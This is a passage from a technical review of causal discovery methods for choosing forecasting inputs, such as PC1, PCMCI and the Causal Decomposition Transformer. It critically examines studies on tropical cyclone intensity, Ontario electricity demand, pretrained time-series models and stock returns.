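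Suppose that humidity at one height has a correlation of 0.6 with a storm's wind speed a day later. Humidity at the next height up has a correlation of 0.54 with that wind speed and 0.9 with humidity at the first height. Its partial correlation with wind speed, given humidity at the first height, is zero because $0.54 - 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0$, so PC1 removes it in step 2. Wind shear, the change in wind with height, has a correlation of −0.4 with the storm's wind speed and −0.2 with humidity at the first height. Its partial correlation is −0.36, so PC1 keeps it. Ranking by correlation would put the redundant humidity series ahead of wind shear.

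At each step, the full PC algorithm tries every combination of other inputs to hold fixed. With 100 inputs left and three to hold fixed, that is 156,849 combinations for each input, whereas PC1 tries one. PC1 can also recover from a poor initial ranking because it works by removing inputs. In the artificial example with two decoys, it might rank the decoys first, as stepwise selection did, but it can still drop them once it holds the real causes fixed.

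Partial correlation can miss nonlinear causes. In the same example, the three real causes that worked only as a product each have zero linear correlation with the target, so PC1 with partial correlation would drop all three in its first step. Runge and colleagues also describe nonlinear tests that can be used instead, but these have less power to detect linear relations in small samples.

The user also has to set a significance threshold. PC1 runs many tests in sequence, each depending on the earlier ones, so the threshold does not correspond to a known error rate as it would in a single test. Runge and colleagues use it to control the length of the list, and choose the value whose listed inputs best fit the target after a penalty for each input. They prefer a list that is too long to one that omits real causes. In simulations with 100 series, five lags and 150 observations, PC1 found more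 than 80% of the real causes, but more than 80% of the inputs on its lists were not causes.

### What PCMCI adds

*PCMCI*, which researchers have also applied to electricity demand, runs PC1 for every series and then tests every possible link again, including those that PC1 removed. The new test is the *momentary conditional independence* (MCI) test. It concludes that there is no link from $X$ to $Y$ at lag $\tau$ if

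$$X_{t-\tau} \perp Y_t \;\mid\; \hat{\mathcal{P}}(Y_t) \setminus \{X_{t-\tau}\},\; \hat{\mathcal{P}}(X_{t-\tau}).$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ is the list of causes that PC1 estimated for a variable. The test thus holds fixed the target's other estimated causes and the input's estimated causes.

With unlimited data, the causes of the target would be enough. The causes of the input help with autocorrelation, the tendency of a series to stay close to its recent values. Take two unrelated series that each depend on their own past:

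$$X_t = aX_{t-1} + \eta^X_t, \qquad Y_t = bY_{t-1} + \eta^Y_t.$$

A test that assumes independent observations will find too many links between autocorrelated series, as with the random walks of Granger and Newbold. The MCI test holds $X_{t-\tau-1}$ and $Y_{t-1}$ fixed, which leaves only the noise terms $\eta^X_{t-\tau}$ and $\eta^Y_t$. These are independent from one time step to the next, so the usual threshold is valid. In simulations at the 5% level, the PC algorithm had false positive rates of up to 25% for some strongly autocorrelated pairs, while PCMCI stayed close to 5% when the relations were linear.

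PCMCI recovers the true graph if the data are unlimited, no common cause is hidden, causal relations stay the same over time, no influence acts within a single time step, and influences do not cancel exactly (faithfulness). Runge and colleagues consider the absence of a link more reliable than its presence, because inferring absence requires weaker assumptions. When measurement errors were as large as the system's random variation, PCMCI identified common causes poorly and reported too many false links.

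Both algorithms are available in Tigramite, a free software package. A forecaster may not need the MCI test, however. The package's tutorial, *Causal discovery with TIGRAMITE*, uses only PC1 to select forecasting inputs, on the grounds that it is faster alone and that correct false positive rates matter less for prediction.

### Pooling many storms

A single storm provides too little data for these tests. A six-day storm recorded every three hours has 48 time steps. If inputs can come from up to three days earlier, the first 24 steps serve only as history, which leaves about 24 observations for choosing among thousands of inputs.

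*Multidata* causal discovery pools the storms. For each target value in each storm, the researcher collects the candidate inputs at their lags, and the independence tests treat the observations from all storms as one sample. This produces one set of inputs for all storms, which is more convenient than running the algorithm on each storm separately and getting a different set each time.

Pooling assumes that the same causal relations hold in all the storms. Those relations may differ between growing and decaying storms, so Ganesh and colleagues aligned the storms in their western Pacific study by the time of lowest pressure. The alignment improved forecasts of all three predicted quantities on the validation storms.

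Differences between storms can also act as confounders. If the sea is warmer in some years, storms in those years may have both moister air and stronger winds, so moisture and wind will be correlated in the pooled data even if moisture has no effect on wind within any one storm. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a similar example with river catchments that share large-scale weather. It presents J-PCMCI+, an extension of PCMCI that can remove confounding by such background conditions even when they are unmeasured. The cyclone studies use simple pooling, which corrects only for conditions included among the candidate inputs.

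### The missing day

A forecast for tomorrow can use only what is known today. In the Pacific study, the inputs had to come from 24 to 72 hours before the target, so they couldn't include any cause that acted in the final 24 hours before it. For example, if a storm will meet strong wind shear ten hours from now, that shear is a direct cause of tomorrow's wind speed, but it can't be measured yet.

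The algorithm then selects substitutes from before the gap, as in the two-step forecasts described earlier. Runge and colleagues (2015) split the remaining uncertainty into two parts. The first comes from noise that acts directly on the target, which also limits one-step forecasts. The second comes from unpredictable changes in the target's causes during the gap, and it tends to grow with the lead time.

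Suppose that humidity affects a storm's wind after three hours, and that humidity values three hours apart have a correlation of 0.9. To predict wind 24 hours ahead, a forecaster needs the humidity 21 hours from now but has only the current value. If humidity depends only on its previous value and noise, the correlation between the current value and the one 21 hours later is $0.9^7$, or about 0.48. Current humidity is still useful, but other variables that influence humidity during the gap may also help.

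### Typhoons in the western Pacific

Ganesh and colleagues used 260 storms from 2001 to 2020, with weather data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. For each storm, they averaged variables such as humidity, vertical air motion and heat flux over the area within 200 km of the centre and over the ring from 200 to 800 km. With the different heights and time lags, this gave 3,978 candidate inputs.

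They trained the models on 150 storms, used 55 others for validation and tested on another 55. They ran PC1 with many thresholds, fitted a forecasting model to each set of inputs it selected and kept the model that did best on the validation storms. The baselines ranked inputs by their lagged correlation with the target, ranked them by their importance in a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) or chose them at random.

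The scores below are for forecasts of maximum wind speed 24 hours ahead in the test storms. $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. The number of inputs is in parentheses.

| Choice of inputs | Linear regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 0.80 (31) | 0.78 (17) |
| Importance in a random forest | 0.79 (420) | not reported |
| Random choice | 0.75 (130) | 0.77 (770) |
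| Lagged correlation | 0.59 (40) | 0.81 (560) |
| All inputs | −0.01 (3,978) | 0.79 (3,978) |

An LSTM, a recurrent neural network, scored 0.75 with all the inputs.

Selecting inputs greatly improved linear regression, mostly because it reduced their number. With all 3,978 inputs, the model explained 98% of the variation in the training storms and none in the test storms. A random choice of 130 inputs raised the test score from −0.01 to 0.75, and PC1 raised it by another 0.05. The random forest was no more accurate with PC1, because it already handled irrelevant inputs well. Its best test score, 0.81, came from inputs chosen by lagged correlation and was the highest for wind in the study. With 55 test storms, differences of one or two hundredths are too small to rank the methods.

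PC1's clearest advantage is that it needs few inputs. A random forest with 17 inputs did about as well as one with 3,978, and among linear models with fewer than 50 inputs, PC1 also beat selection by importance. This would be expected of a method that removes near-duplicates, such as humidity at neighboring heights. The competing methods don't remove them, because they rank inputs without checking whether a new one adds anything to those already chosen. Stepwise selection and penalised regression do take this into account, without claiming to find causes. The study included no such method, so it cannot show whether PC1 did well because it selected causes or because it avoided duplicates.

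PC1 compares less well with lagged correlation on the other two targets. For minimum air pressure, linear regression scored 0.89 with 17 inputs from PC1 and 0.92 with 440 inputs from lagged correlation. For rainfall, it scored 0.62 with 90 inputs from PC1 and 0.64 with 120 from lagged correlation.

Even the low score of 0.59 for lagged correlation is doubtful. The study's supplement lists mean absolute errors, which give less weight to large misses. The linear model with inputs from lagged correlation has a mean absolute error of 1.70 metres per second, compared with 1.89 for PC1. The 0.59 score and the 1.70 error can both be right only if the lagged-correlation model was usually closer than the PC1 model but sometimes missed by a wide margin. No other wind model shows this pattern on the test storms, so one of the two figures may be wrong or come from a different model.

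It is also unclear how much the weather inputs contribute to the scores. Wind speed changes gradually, so a forecaster might get part of the 0.80 from the storm's current state alone. The 31 inputs from PC1 include the storm's own wind speed and pressure 24 hours before the target, but the study has no model that uses only these.

### Why PCMCI chose worse inputs than PC1

Ganesh and colleagues also tried PCMCI. When inputs could be as recent as six hours before the target, PCMCI and PC1 led to similar forecasts. When the gap had to be at least 24 hours, the forecasts from PCMCI became much worse. They note that PCMCI's main strength, avoiding false links between autocorrelated series, matters more for finding causes than for prediction. This explains why PCMCI did not improve the forecasts, but it does not explain why they became so much worse at 24 hours.

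A likely reason is that the MCI test discards the lasting part of an input, which is what a forecaster needs at longer lead times. In the humidity example, for a forecast 24 hours ahead, current humidity has a correlation of 0.48 with the later humidity that will affect the wind. If the test also holds fixed the humidity three hours earlier, only the latest change in humidity remains, and the partial correlation is 0.23. For a forecast six hours ahead, the two figures are 0.90 and 0.67. The correlations with the wind itself are all weaker, because other things affect the wind too. Many useful inputs may therefore fail the MCI test at 24 hours.

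The long gap also weakens the argument for the MCI test. The test's false positive rate is correct if only independent noise remains after it holds the causes fixed. At a lead time of 24 hours, some direct causes lie in the gap, and the test cannot hold them fixed. Two forecasts issued three hours apart share most of the events in their gaps, so their errors are correlated.

PC1 gave better forecasts than PCMCI, even though it has weaker control over false causes. This suggests that the improvement did not come from identifying causes more accurately. The MCI test is designed to measure the effect of a fresh change in the input, but a forecaster can also benefit from a condition that has lasted for days.

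### Hurricanes in the Atlantic

Ganesh, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Multidata causal discovery for statistical hurricane intensity forecasting*, applied PC1 to the Statistical Hurricane Intensity Prediction Scheme (SHIPS), a linear regression that has been part of operational forecasting in the United States since 1991. The developers of SHIPS choose its inputs partly from their knowledge of storms. The research team, which includes SHIPS developers, wanted to find useful inputs that the model lacked.

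The study used 247 Atlantic storms from 2000 to 2021 and 214 candidate inputs. The target was the change in wind speed over the next 24, 48, 72, 96 or 120 hours. This is harder to predict than the future wind speed because the storm's current wind speed, which is already known, is subtracted out. Every input came from the time of the forecast, with no earlier lags, so for a five-day forecast the gap between inputs and target was five days.

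The authors set aside 31 storms for testing and split the other 216 into training and validation sets seven times. For each split, they ran PC1 with 24 thresholds and kept the set of inputs that gave the best validation score. In one experiment, PC1 could drop the existing SHIPS inputs. At lead times of up to 72 hours, linear models using the inputs PC1 selected had a higher median test score than linear models using inputs ranked by correlation or random forest importance, or those built without selection. PC1 had no advantage at 96 and 120 hours.

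A new input was considered for SHIPS only if it was in at least four of the seven best models. Of the six inputs on the final list, three measure wind shear, mostly in the lower atmosphere, and two measure humidity near the surface over different areas around the storm. The last is potential vorticity (a measure of the rotation and layering of the air) at a height of about 5 to 6 km.

Adding the six inputs to a version of SHIPS with 21 inputs improved the linear model's forecasts up to 72 hours ahead but worsened them beyond that. At 120 hours, the $R^2$ was negative, so predicting the average change every time would have been more accurate. A neural network did better with the six inputs at every lead time. The authors conclude that the relation between these inputs and the storm is roughly linear over short periods but not over longer ones.

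This matters for the invariance argument, which holds for the true relation between the causes and the target. If that relation is curved, its best straight-line approximation changes when the inputs move to a different range. A linear model can therefore fail in new conditions even if all its inputs are causes and the mechanism stays the same.

The neural network predicted more strengthening when the air was humid between 200 and 800 km from the storm's centre, but less when it was humid within 500 km. The authors had expected moisture near the centre to help a storm strengthen, and they suggest that the network was responding to the difference in humidity between the two areas. Because the areas overlap, the two inputs partly measure the same air, which makes their separate effects hard to interpret as causal.

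### A test in the operational model

The study then tested the six inputs in the 2025 version of SHIPS, which has 28 inputs, following its developers' procedure for annual updates. The model was trained on Atlantic storms from 1982 to 2021. A new input had to increase the explained variation by at least 0.2%, averaged over five consecutive forecast intervals, and its weight had to be significant at the 99% level in at least five intervals. Three of the six passed: a measure of wind shear through much of the lower and middle atmosphere, humidity near the surface within 500 km, and potential vorticity. All three remained significant when added together.

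They compared SHIPS with and without the three inputs on storms from 2022 to 2024, using only information that would have been available at the time. There were 794 forecasts at 12 hours and 114 at 168 hours. The new inputs reduced the mean absolute error at every lead time. The improvement was largest at 120 to 168 hours, the only lead times at which it was statistically significant (at the 90% level).

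In the earlier experiments, PC1 had an advantage only up to 72 hours, while in the operational model, SHIPS, the gains came mainly after that. The difference is probably because SHIPS also uses a weather model's forecasts of conditions along the storm's expected path, which give it estimates of the wind shear and humidity the storm will meet. Over short periods, the storm's present strength and recent trend dominate, which leaves less for the new inputs to improve.

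The operational test is good evidence that the three inputs are useful, because the storms came after all the data used to find the inputs and the baseline was a model that experts had refined for decades. It is weaker evidence for choosing inputs by causal discovery, because the screening rules favor inputs that predict well and no inputs chosen by another method went through the same procedure. Ranking inputs by correlation or importance might have found equally useful ones.

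### Are the selected inputs causes?

Both studies used forecasting skill to choose the threshold for PC1. In the Atlantic study, the thresholds ranged from 0.0001 to 0.6. At 0.6, an irrelevant input would pass a single test 60% of the time, so the loosest settings barely test for independence. Ganesh and colleagues justify the procedure by assuming that causes improve forecasts for new storms and that spurious inputs make them worse. Because they used this assumption to select the inputs, the good forecasts aren't independent evidence that the inputs are causes.

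The researchers caution that their result "should not be interpreted as truth" for something as complex as storm intensity. In the Pacific study, they add that inputs chosen because of a hidden common cause may fail if conditions change.

The physical interpretation of the Pacific results is also debatable. PC1 favored the flow of air into the storm near the surface and out of it higher up, while lagged correlation favored upward motion in between. The authors regard upward motion as a consequence of these flows and see its removal as a success for causal discovery. But they also explain that upward motion can strengthen a storm. If so, the flows affect wind speed through upward motion, which is then the more direct cause. Air that enters near the surface must rise before it leaves at the top, so the three measurements describe one circulation, and a statistical test may keep whichever of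 them happens to predict best a day ahead.

Wind shear in the lowest part of the atmosphere and humidity near the surface are among both the 31 Pacific inputs and the six Atlantic additions. The two studies used different storms, so this partial agreement supports a causal reading. But both used the same weather reconstruction and nearly the same method, so they could also share errors.

Neither study tests the main promise of causal inputs, which is accuracy under a large shift. The test storms were new to the models, but they came from the same ocean and a similar climate as the training storms. In the Pacific study, the years also overlapped: training and validation storms were from 2001 to 2020, and test storms were from 2017 to 2020. Under a mild shift like this, a non-causal relation can remain as reliable as a causal one, which may be why random forests with non-causal inputs did so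 well. A harder test would select inputs and fit a model in one ocean, then apply that model unchanged in another. For the Atlantic, the authors instead selected new inputs and fitted new models.

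## City electricity demand: causal inputs for neural forecasters

In their 2025 study of household electricity demand in southern Ontario, Zhang and colleagues run two tests that the cyclone studies lacked. They compare causal discovery with a non-causal method that also removes near-duplicate inputs, and they test both methods in extreme weather.

The models forecast hourly electricity demand in nine cities and regions, including Toronto, Ottawa and Kingston, using records from January 2018 to March 2024. Each forecast covers the next 24 hours and uses data from the past week. The weather data are eight series for each city from ERA5, the reconstruction that the cyclone studies also used.

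The study trains three kinds of neural network. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) processes the history hour by hour and learns what to keep in memory. A TCN (temporal convolutional network) slides small filters along the history, with wider spacing in each successive layer to cover longer stretches. PatchTST cuts the history into overlapping 16-hour pieces and learns how much weight to give each piece.

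Each network uses four sets of inputs in turn. All four contain past demand, the calendar and the number of customers. One has no weather data, another has all eight weather series, a third has only the weather series chosen by a non-causal filter, and the last has only those chosen by PCMCI.

### Which weather variables each method kept

The filter keeps a weather variable if its mutual information with demand exceeds 0.025. This threshold is low, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22 if the variables are normally distributed. The filter then drops any variable whose correlation with one already kept exceeds 0.8. PCMCI, which tests each link while holding other likely causes fixed, kept fewer variables.

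| Weather variable | Filter | PCMCI |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | kept | kept |
| Precipitation | kept | kept |
| Surface temperature | dropped | kept |
| Solar radiation | kept | dropped |
| Long-wave (heat) radiation | kept | dropped |
| Water in the air column | kept | dropped |
| Cloud cover | dropped | dropped |
| Dew point | dropped | dropped |

Radiation shows how the methods differ. Sunshine warms the air, so people switch on their air conditioners. If radiation affects demand only in this way, sunny and cloudy hours with the same temperature have the same demand on average, and radiation fails a test that holds temperature fixed. The filter never holds temperature fixed, so radiation's overall relation with demand is enough for it to pass. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for why cloud cover and moisture are dropped.

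This interpretation is plausible but incomplete. Sunlight also warms homes through their windows and reduces the need for lighting, and neither effect depends on the outdoor air temperature. PCMCI also selected two temperature series, which casts doubt on a strictly causal interpretation. If neither series exactly measures the temperature that people respond to, both can pass the test, like the two inaccurate thermometers in the earlier example.

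Some of solar radiation's apparent value to the filter probably comes from its link to the time of day, since radiation is zero at night and peaks around noon. Every input set already includes the time of day. A selection method could discount this overlap without causal reasoning by measuring what radiation adds to the calendar and past demand.

PCMCI also searched only for causes acting within five hours, while the forecasts extend to 24 hours. The networks receive only past weather, so, as in the cyclone forecasts, useful inputs may include substitutes for tomorrow's temperature, such as today's cloud cover and moisture. A search for short-term causes can remove these inputs.

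Zhang and colleagues do not report which independence test they used. The choice matters because households may use more electricity in both hot and cold weather, and a linear test over the whole year can understate this relation between temperature and demand.

### Accuracy in ordinary weather

Zhang and colleagues trained the networks on two-year windows and averaged the errors over six test periods. The table shows in how many of the nine cities the causal inputs gave the lowest mean absolute error, and how their error compares, on average across all nine, with that of the other input sets.

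| Network | Cities where causal inputs were best | Compared with no weather | Compared with all weather | Compared with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 7 (one tied) | −3.8% | −6.2% | −2.3% |
| TCN | 3 | −2.6% | −2.9% | −0.8% |
| PatchTST | 5 (one tied) | −2.0% | −3.2% | −1.9% |

The study reports that, with TCN, the causal inputs did best in four cities, the same number as the filter. But its figures show only three, because the network without weather inputs had the lowest error in Hamilton, at 8.25 megawatt-hours (MWh) compared with 8.47 for the causal inputs. The filter therefore leads by four cities to three.

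Counting cities also gives trivial and substantial differences equal weight. In a version published in 2026, Zhang and colleagues added two older methods, a random forest and SARIMAX (a linear model with seasonal terms). With SARIMAX, the causal inputs were again best in seven cities, including London, where their error was 23.82 MWh and the filter's was 23.83. For random forests, the study reports that the causal inputs were best in seven cities, but by its own figures they were best in five.

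The choice of network mattered more than the choice of weather inputs. In all nine cities, PatchTST without any weather data was more accurate than GRU or TCN with any of the four sets.

It is hard to tell how much of the remaining difference is noise, because Zhang and colleagues report neither repeated training runs nor error bars for these comparisons. A network's forecasts vary with its random starting weights. With TCN, the error was 14% lower with the causal inputs than with the filter's in Kingston, but 13% higher in Ottawa. If training noise causes even part of these differences, an average advantage of 1% or 2% is weak evidence that causal inputs help any one network.

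The results favor PCMCI somewhat more when taken together. Its inputs beat the filter's in 19 of the 27 combinations of network and city, lost in seven and tied in one. Ignoring the tie, coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. But the 27 results are not independent, since the cities share much of their weather and the same test periods.

PCMCI therefore probably has a small advantage over this particular filter, but causality may not be the reason. The filter reduced the GRU's error by an average of 4.0% compared with using all the weather variables, about two thirds of PCMCI's reduction. It kept five weather variables, while PCMCI kept three. Zhang and colleagues chose the filter's threshold by inspecting the data and describe the filter as a reasonable baseline rather than an aggressively tuned one. A stricter filter that also kept three variables would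 have shown more clearly whether it matters which variables remain.

### Extreme weather in Toronto and Ottawa

The case for causal inputs depends more on accuracy in unusual conditions than on average accuracy. For Toronto and Ottawa only, Zhang and colleagues retrained the networks on data up to 10 March 2023 and looked for extreme weather in the following year. They classed a 24-hour period as extreme if, for more than half of its hours, temperature or precipitation was below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. The figures are mean absolute errors in MWh.

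| City | Network | No weather | All weather | Filter | Causal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | GRU | 45.62 | 48.35 | 45.46 | 47.65 |
| Toronto | TCN | 44.73 | 45.15 | 43.53 | 44.88 |
| Toronto | PatchTST | 42.13 | 47.79 | 47.81 | 40.13 |
| Ottawa | GRU | 38.25 | 27.23 | 34.13 | 38.89 |
| Ottawa | TCN | 29.19 | 26.48 | 26.10 | 27.12 |
| Ottawa | PatchTST | 26.13 | 24.80 | 26.41 | 23.69 |

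PatchTST with causal inputs had the lowest error in both cities. Zhang and colleagues conclude that causal selection improves robustness under distribution shift and suggest that networks like PatchTST benefit most from removing redundant inputs.

The results for the other two networks, GRU and TCN, do not support the general claim. The causal inputs were never the best set for either network. In three of the four combinations of network and city, they did worse than no weather inputs, and with the GRU in Ottawa the error was 43% higher than with all eight variables. A forecaster who had already chosen PatchTST would have some reason to prefer the causal inputs, but the evidence covers only two cities and one test year, and it has no error bars.

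Even the result for PatchTST depends on the error measure. In Toronto, its average percentage error was 5.70% both with the causal inputs and without weather. The study reports a 6.56% improvement over the second-best configuration, but that figure compares PatchTST with a TCN rather than with the PatchTST configuration that tied.

A model's error can also be low in extreme weather yet well above its ordinary error. In Toronto, PatchTST's error in extreme weather was 65% above its ordinary error with causal inputs and 60% above it without weather inputs. In Ottawa, it was 54% above with causal inputs and 69% above without weather inputs. These comparisons are rough, because the ordinary errors come from other training and test periods, but they show no consistent gain in stability from causal inputs.

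The shift was mild. By definition, about a tenth of the training hours lay beyond the temperature limits, so the networks had already learned from such weather. The test also did not select days on which the relation between temperature and demand had changed. The records include a likely concept shift, because the COVID-19 pandemic kept many people at home from 2020. Results for each test period might have shown whether causal inputs helped then, but the study reports only averages.

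The 2026 version adds a test of inaccurate weather data. Zhang and colleagues trained PatchTST for Toronto on the original data, then multiplied the weather values in the test year by random factors that changed them by up to 50%. They repeated the random changes five times. The causal inputs gave the lowest error at every noise level, although their error rose slightly faster with noise than the other sets' did. All five repetitions used the same trained network, so they cannot show whether the causal inputs' initial advantage would survive retraining.

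Disturbing the weather data changed the error, so the version of PatchTST used here must combine the series in some way. The original PatchTST processes each series separately, which would prevent weather from directly affecting the demand forecast.

### Building the graph into the network

When selection comes before training, the network cannot recover an input that the selection wrongly removed. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond All-to-All*, instead build a causal graph into the network. The first version of their model, from 2025, was CAIFormer. It runs the PC algorithm on the training data and then divides the past of all the series into four groups for each target:

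- the target's own history;
- its direct causes and direct effects;
- effects that it shares with other causes, together with those other causes;
- everything else, which the model treats as spurious.

Separate parts of the network process the first three groups, and a final layer combines their forecasts. In a temperature forecast, for example, wind direction is a direct cause because it brings warm or cold air. Rain is an effect of both temperature and air pressure. Humidity belongs to the last group if it correlates with temperature only because wind direction influences both.

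The first three groups make up the target and its Markov blanket. The blanket includes variables other than the target's direct causes, and the invariance argument does not cover them. The PC graph in CAIFormer also has no time lags, so it cannot use time order to determine the direction of a link, and it leaves some directions undetermined. Putting causes and effects in the same group makes the model less dependent on those directions, but the robustness argument depends on keeping causes and effects separate.

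The shared effects get special treatment. Take the earlier example in which electricity demand $Y$ and the gas price $S$ are unrelated but both influence the electricity price $C$. The gas price alone says nothing about demand, so the average of an ideal forecast $f(C,S)$ over all electricity prices that go with a given gas price should be the same for every gas price. A fitted model will violate this condition to some extent. CAIFormer estimates the violation $\Phi f$ and subtracts it:

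$$\Phi f = \mathbb{E}[f(C,S) \mid S] - \mathbb{E}[Y], \qquad \Psi f = f - \Phi f.$$

Zhang, Du and colleagues prove that the corrected forecast $\Psi f$ reduces the expected squared error by exactly the average square of the violation:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(Y-\Psi f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\Phi f)^2].$$

The correction therefore cannot do harm if demand and the gas price are unrelated and the model knows $\Phi f$ exactly. But if cold weather raises both, the correction removes useful information. The proof also compares the two forecasts under a single distribution, so it gives no guarantee if conditions change.

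The researchers tested CAIFormer on six standard data sets covering electricity transformers, weather and exchange rates. In 2026 they revised the model, renamed it the Causal Decomposition Transformer (CDT) and compared it with 15 other models on eight data sets. CDT had the lowest mean squared error on seven, 0.6% to 2.3% below that of the next-best model. On the eighth, one of the four electricity transformer sets, its error was 0.358, compared with 0.341 for SEMPO.

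These benchmarks contain no deliberate shift. The researchers trained on the earlier part of each record and tested on the later part, as most forecasting studies do. The weather data cover only 2020, so training ended in September and testing began in October. This split introduces some seasonal change, but the researchers did not separate its effect from ordinary forecasting error.

Its robustness tests instead vary the random seed and the causal graph. CAIFormer's scores differed little across training runs with five random seeds. CDT starts with the PC graph and adjusts it during training, and its error changed little even when the researchers removed 30% of the links. When they prevented the model from adjusting the graph, the error rose by up to 18%.

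If a model forecasts almost as well with a damaged graph, its accuracy is little evidence that the original graph was correct. The graph still seems to help as a starting point, since CDT's error on the weather data was 0.239 with it and 0.252 with a random start. Comparing it with a start from simple correlations would have shown whether the causal part of the graph mattered.

The CAIFormer scores have a more basic problem, because the researchers chose the model's learning rate, batch size and final trained state by their performance on the test data. The reported accuracy is therefore too high by an unknown amount. If CDT was tuned and selected the same way, its small margins would be difficult to trust.

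### Pretrained forecasters and extra inputs

The Ontario networks learned from scratch how weather affects demand, and each additional series gave them more opportunity to fit noise. A pretrained time series foundation model needs no further training and infers how a new series relates to its inputs from their history alone. This removes the risk of fitting additional weights to noise, although the model's forecasts can still rely on a coincidental relation in the history that does not last.

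Extra inputs help these models on average, especially when the inputs' future values are known. *t0* (2026) reports that extra inputs raised its model's skill score on a public benchmark by 6.3 points when their future values were available, but by 2.7 points when the model had only their past values. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) found that weather data clearly improved forecasts of wind and solar generation, but reduced the normalised error of electricity demand forecasts by only 0.1% to 0.3%.

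Irrelevant inputs appear to do limited harm. *UniCA* (2025) adds a trained module that feeds extra inputs into a pretrained model, and its average accuracy stayed stable when the researchers added a series of pure noise to every data set. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired simple artificial series with unrelated ones. When Chronos-2 was given the unrelated series without further training, its error relative to a forecast of the historical mean fell from 0.54 to 0.52, while its error relative to repeating the last value rose from 0.61 to 0.67.

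Useless inputs may do little harm partly because the models make little use of even good ones. Ghoroghchian and colleagues also gave Chronos-2 a perfect leading indicator, a copy of the target that ran ahead of it. On random walks, this reduced the relative error only from 1.02 to 0.98. They then used flow records from two points on the Delaware River, about 14 hours apart. Adding the upstream data reduced error by 24.2% for DLinear, a linear model with 840 weights, but by 5.9% for Chronos-2. Chronos-2 was much more accurate than DLinear without the upstream data, and the two were almost equally accurate with it.

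Part of the weakness may come from pretraining. *Chronos-2* (2025) reports that the model learned to use multiple series entirely from synthetic data. In experiments by Ghoroghchian and colleagues, additional training on leading indicators improved the model's use of them, but training on all their tasks together brought only marginal gains. *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (2026) found that TabPFN-TS used simple artificial relationships better than Chronos-2, especially over short horizons.

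A model can depend too much on an input's future values when they are available. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) compared four pretrained models with four trained from scratch on electricity demand. Chronos-2 was the most accurate when the future inputs were known or well forecast, but its accuracy fell as they became noisier. TimesNet, which was trained from scratch, withstood severe noise better. So even an input that causes demand can be a poor choice if its future values are hard to predict.

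Confounding is harder to deal with, and adding the confounder as an input, a common remedy for spurious correlation, does not solve it. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* compared a model's response to the same change in an input when given confounded data and when given randomised data. The difference between the two responses should disappear once the model also has the confounder's past and future values, as it does for ordinary regression. Adding the future values to the past ones reduced the difference by only 42% for Chronos-2 and 12% for TimesFM-2.5, and increased it by 7% for TiRex-2.

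Removing a confounded input before forecasting would prevent this error if the input has no effect of its own. If it does have an effect, as in these simulations, removing it also discards real information. Another solution is additional training on simulated interventions, which in the study's best version reduced the difference by 52% to 61% and increased ordinary forecasting error by 1% to 3%.

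Even when every input is a true cause, forecasts can get worse if the inputs move beyond their past range. In *WhatIf-Bench*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) used simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks in which every extra input influences the target. The models' skill, measured as the improvement over repeating the last value, was between 48% and 85% when future inputs took values from the history. It fell to between −7% and 50% when the inputs moved beyond their past range. Linear regression dropped from 49% to −7%, while pretrained models and general-purpose language models kept more of their skill.

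As with the curved relations in the hurricane study, a model can forecast poorly even when the mechanism is unchanged if it has not learned the mechanism's shape in the new range. When Pan and colleagues forecast downstream flow from upstream flow in real rivers, the error of all six pretrained models grew as upstream flow moved further outside its historical range. Selecting causal inputs could not have prevented this, because upstream flow was already a cause of downstream flow.

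None of these studies gives a pretrained forecaster inputs selected by causal discovery, so whether such selection still helps remains open. The experiment would take little compute. *Chronos-2* (2026) notes that users can try different inputs without retraining, and the model can process 100 series in under a second on a mid-range graphics processor. Repeating the Ontario comparison this way would also avoid its problem with training noise, because the same fixed model would make the forecasts from all four input sets.

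## Stock returns: causal selection against stepwise selection

Most of the extreme days in the Ontario study were similar to days the networks had already learned from. Financial crises are a harsher test. In *Causality-Inspired Models for Financial Time Series Forecasting*, Oliveira and colleagues forecast the monthly return of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. They compared the errors in crises with those in normal months.

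Very little of a monthly stock return is predictable. According to *Quantile Predictions for Equity Premium using Penalized Quantile Regression* (2025), the S&P 500 earned an average of 0.7% a month more than a risk-free investment between 1926 and 2021, with a standard deviation of 5.4%. Even a good forecast will therefore be wrong by several percentage points in a typical month.

Oliveira and colleagues used data from 2000 to 2022. The candidate inputs were the fund's previous return and a large set of monthly US economic indicators, covering output, employment, housing, credit, interest rates and prices. The researchers selected inputs using all the data up to a given month, fitted a linear regression to the selected inputs and forecast the next month's return. Then they added that next month to the training data and repeated all three steps.

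The researchers' non-causal method is stepwise selection, which adds or removes one input at a time according to the effect on the squared error. Their causal methods are a conditional Granger test, VAR-LiNGAM and DYNOTEARS. They also tried PCMCI and invariant causal prediction but give no forecasts from either. PCMCI took about two weeks to process 136 indicators over about 200 time steps. Invariant causal prediction returned an empty set because it rejects every set of inputs if a crisis affects returns directly.

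The crises include the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020–2021 and several short shocks, such as the market falls of August 2011 and August 2015.

### VAR-LiNGAM: direction from the shape of the noise

Granger tests and PCMCI rely on time order to tell cause from effect. In monthly data, a change in interest rates and the market's reaction to it often fall in the same month, so time order can't show which came first. VAR-LiNGAM and DYNOTEARS estimate these same-period links together with the lagged ones. Both use the model

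$$x_t = B_0 x_t + \sum_{\tau \ge 1} B_\tau x_{t-\tau} + e_t,$$

where $x_t$ contains the values of all the series in month $t$, $B_0$ contains the weights of the same-period links, $B_\tau$ contains those of the links at lag $\tau$, and $e_t$ is noise.

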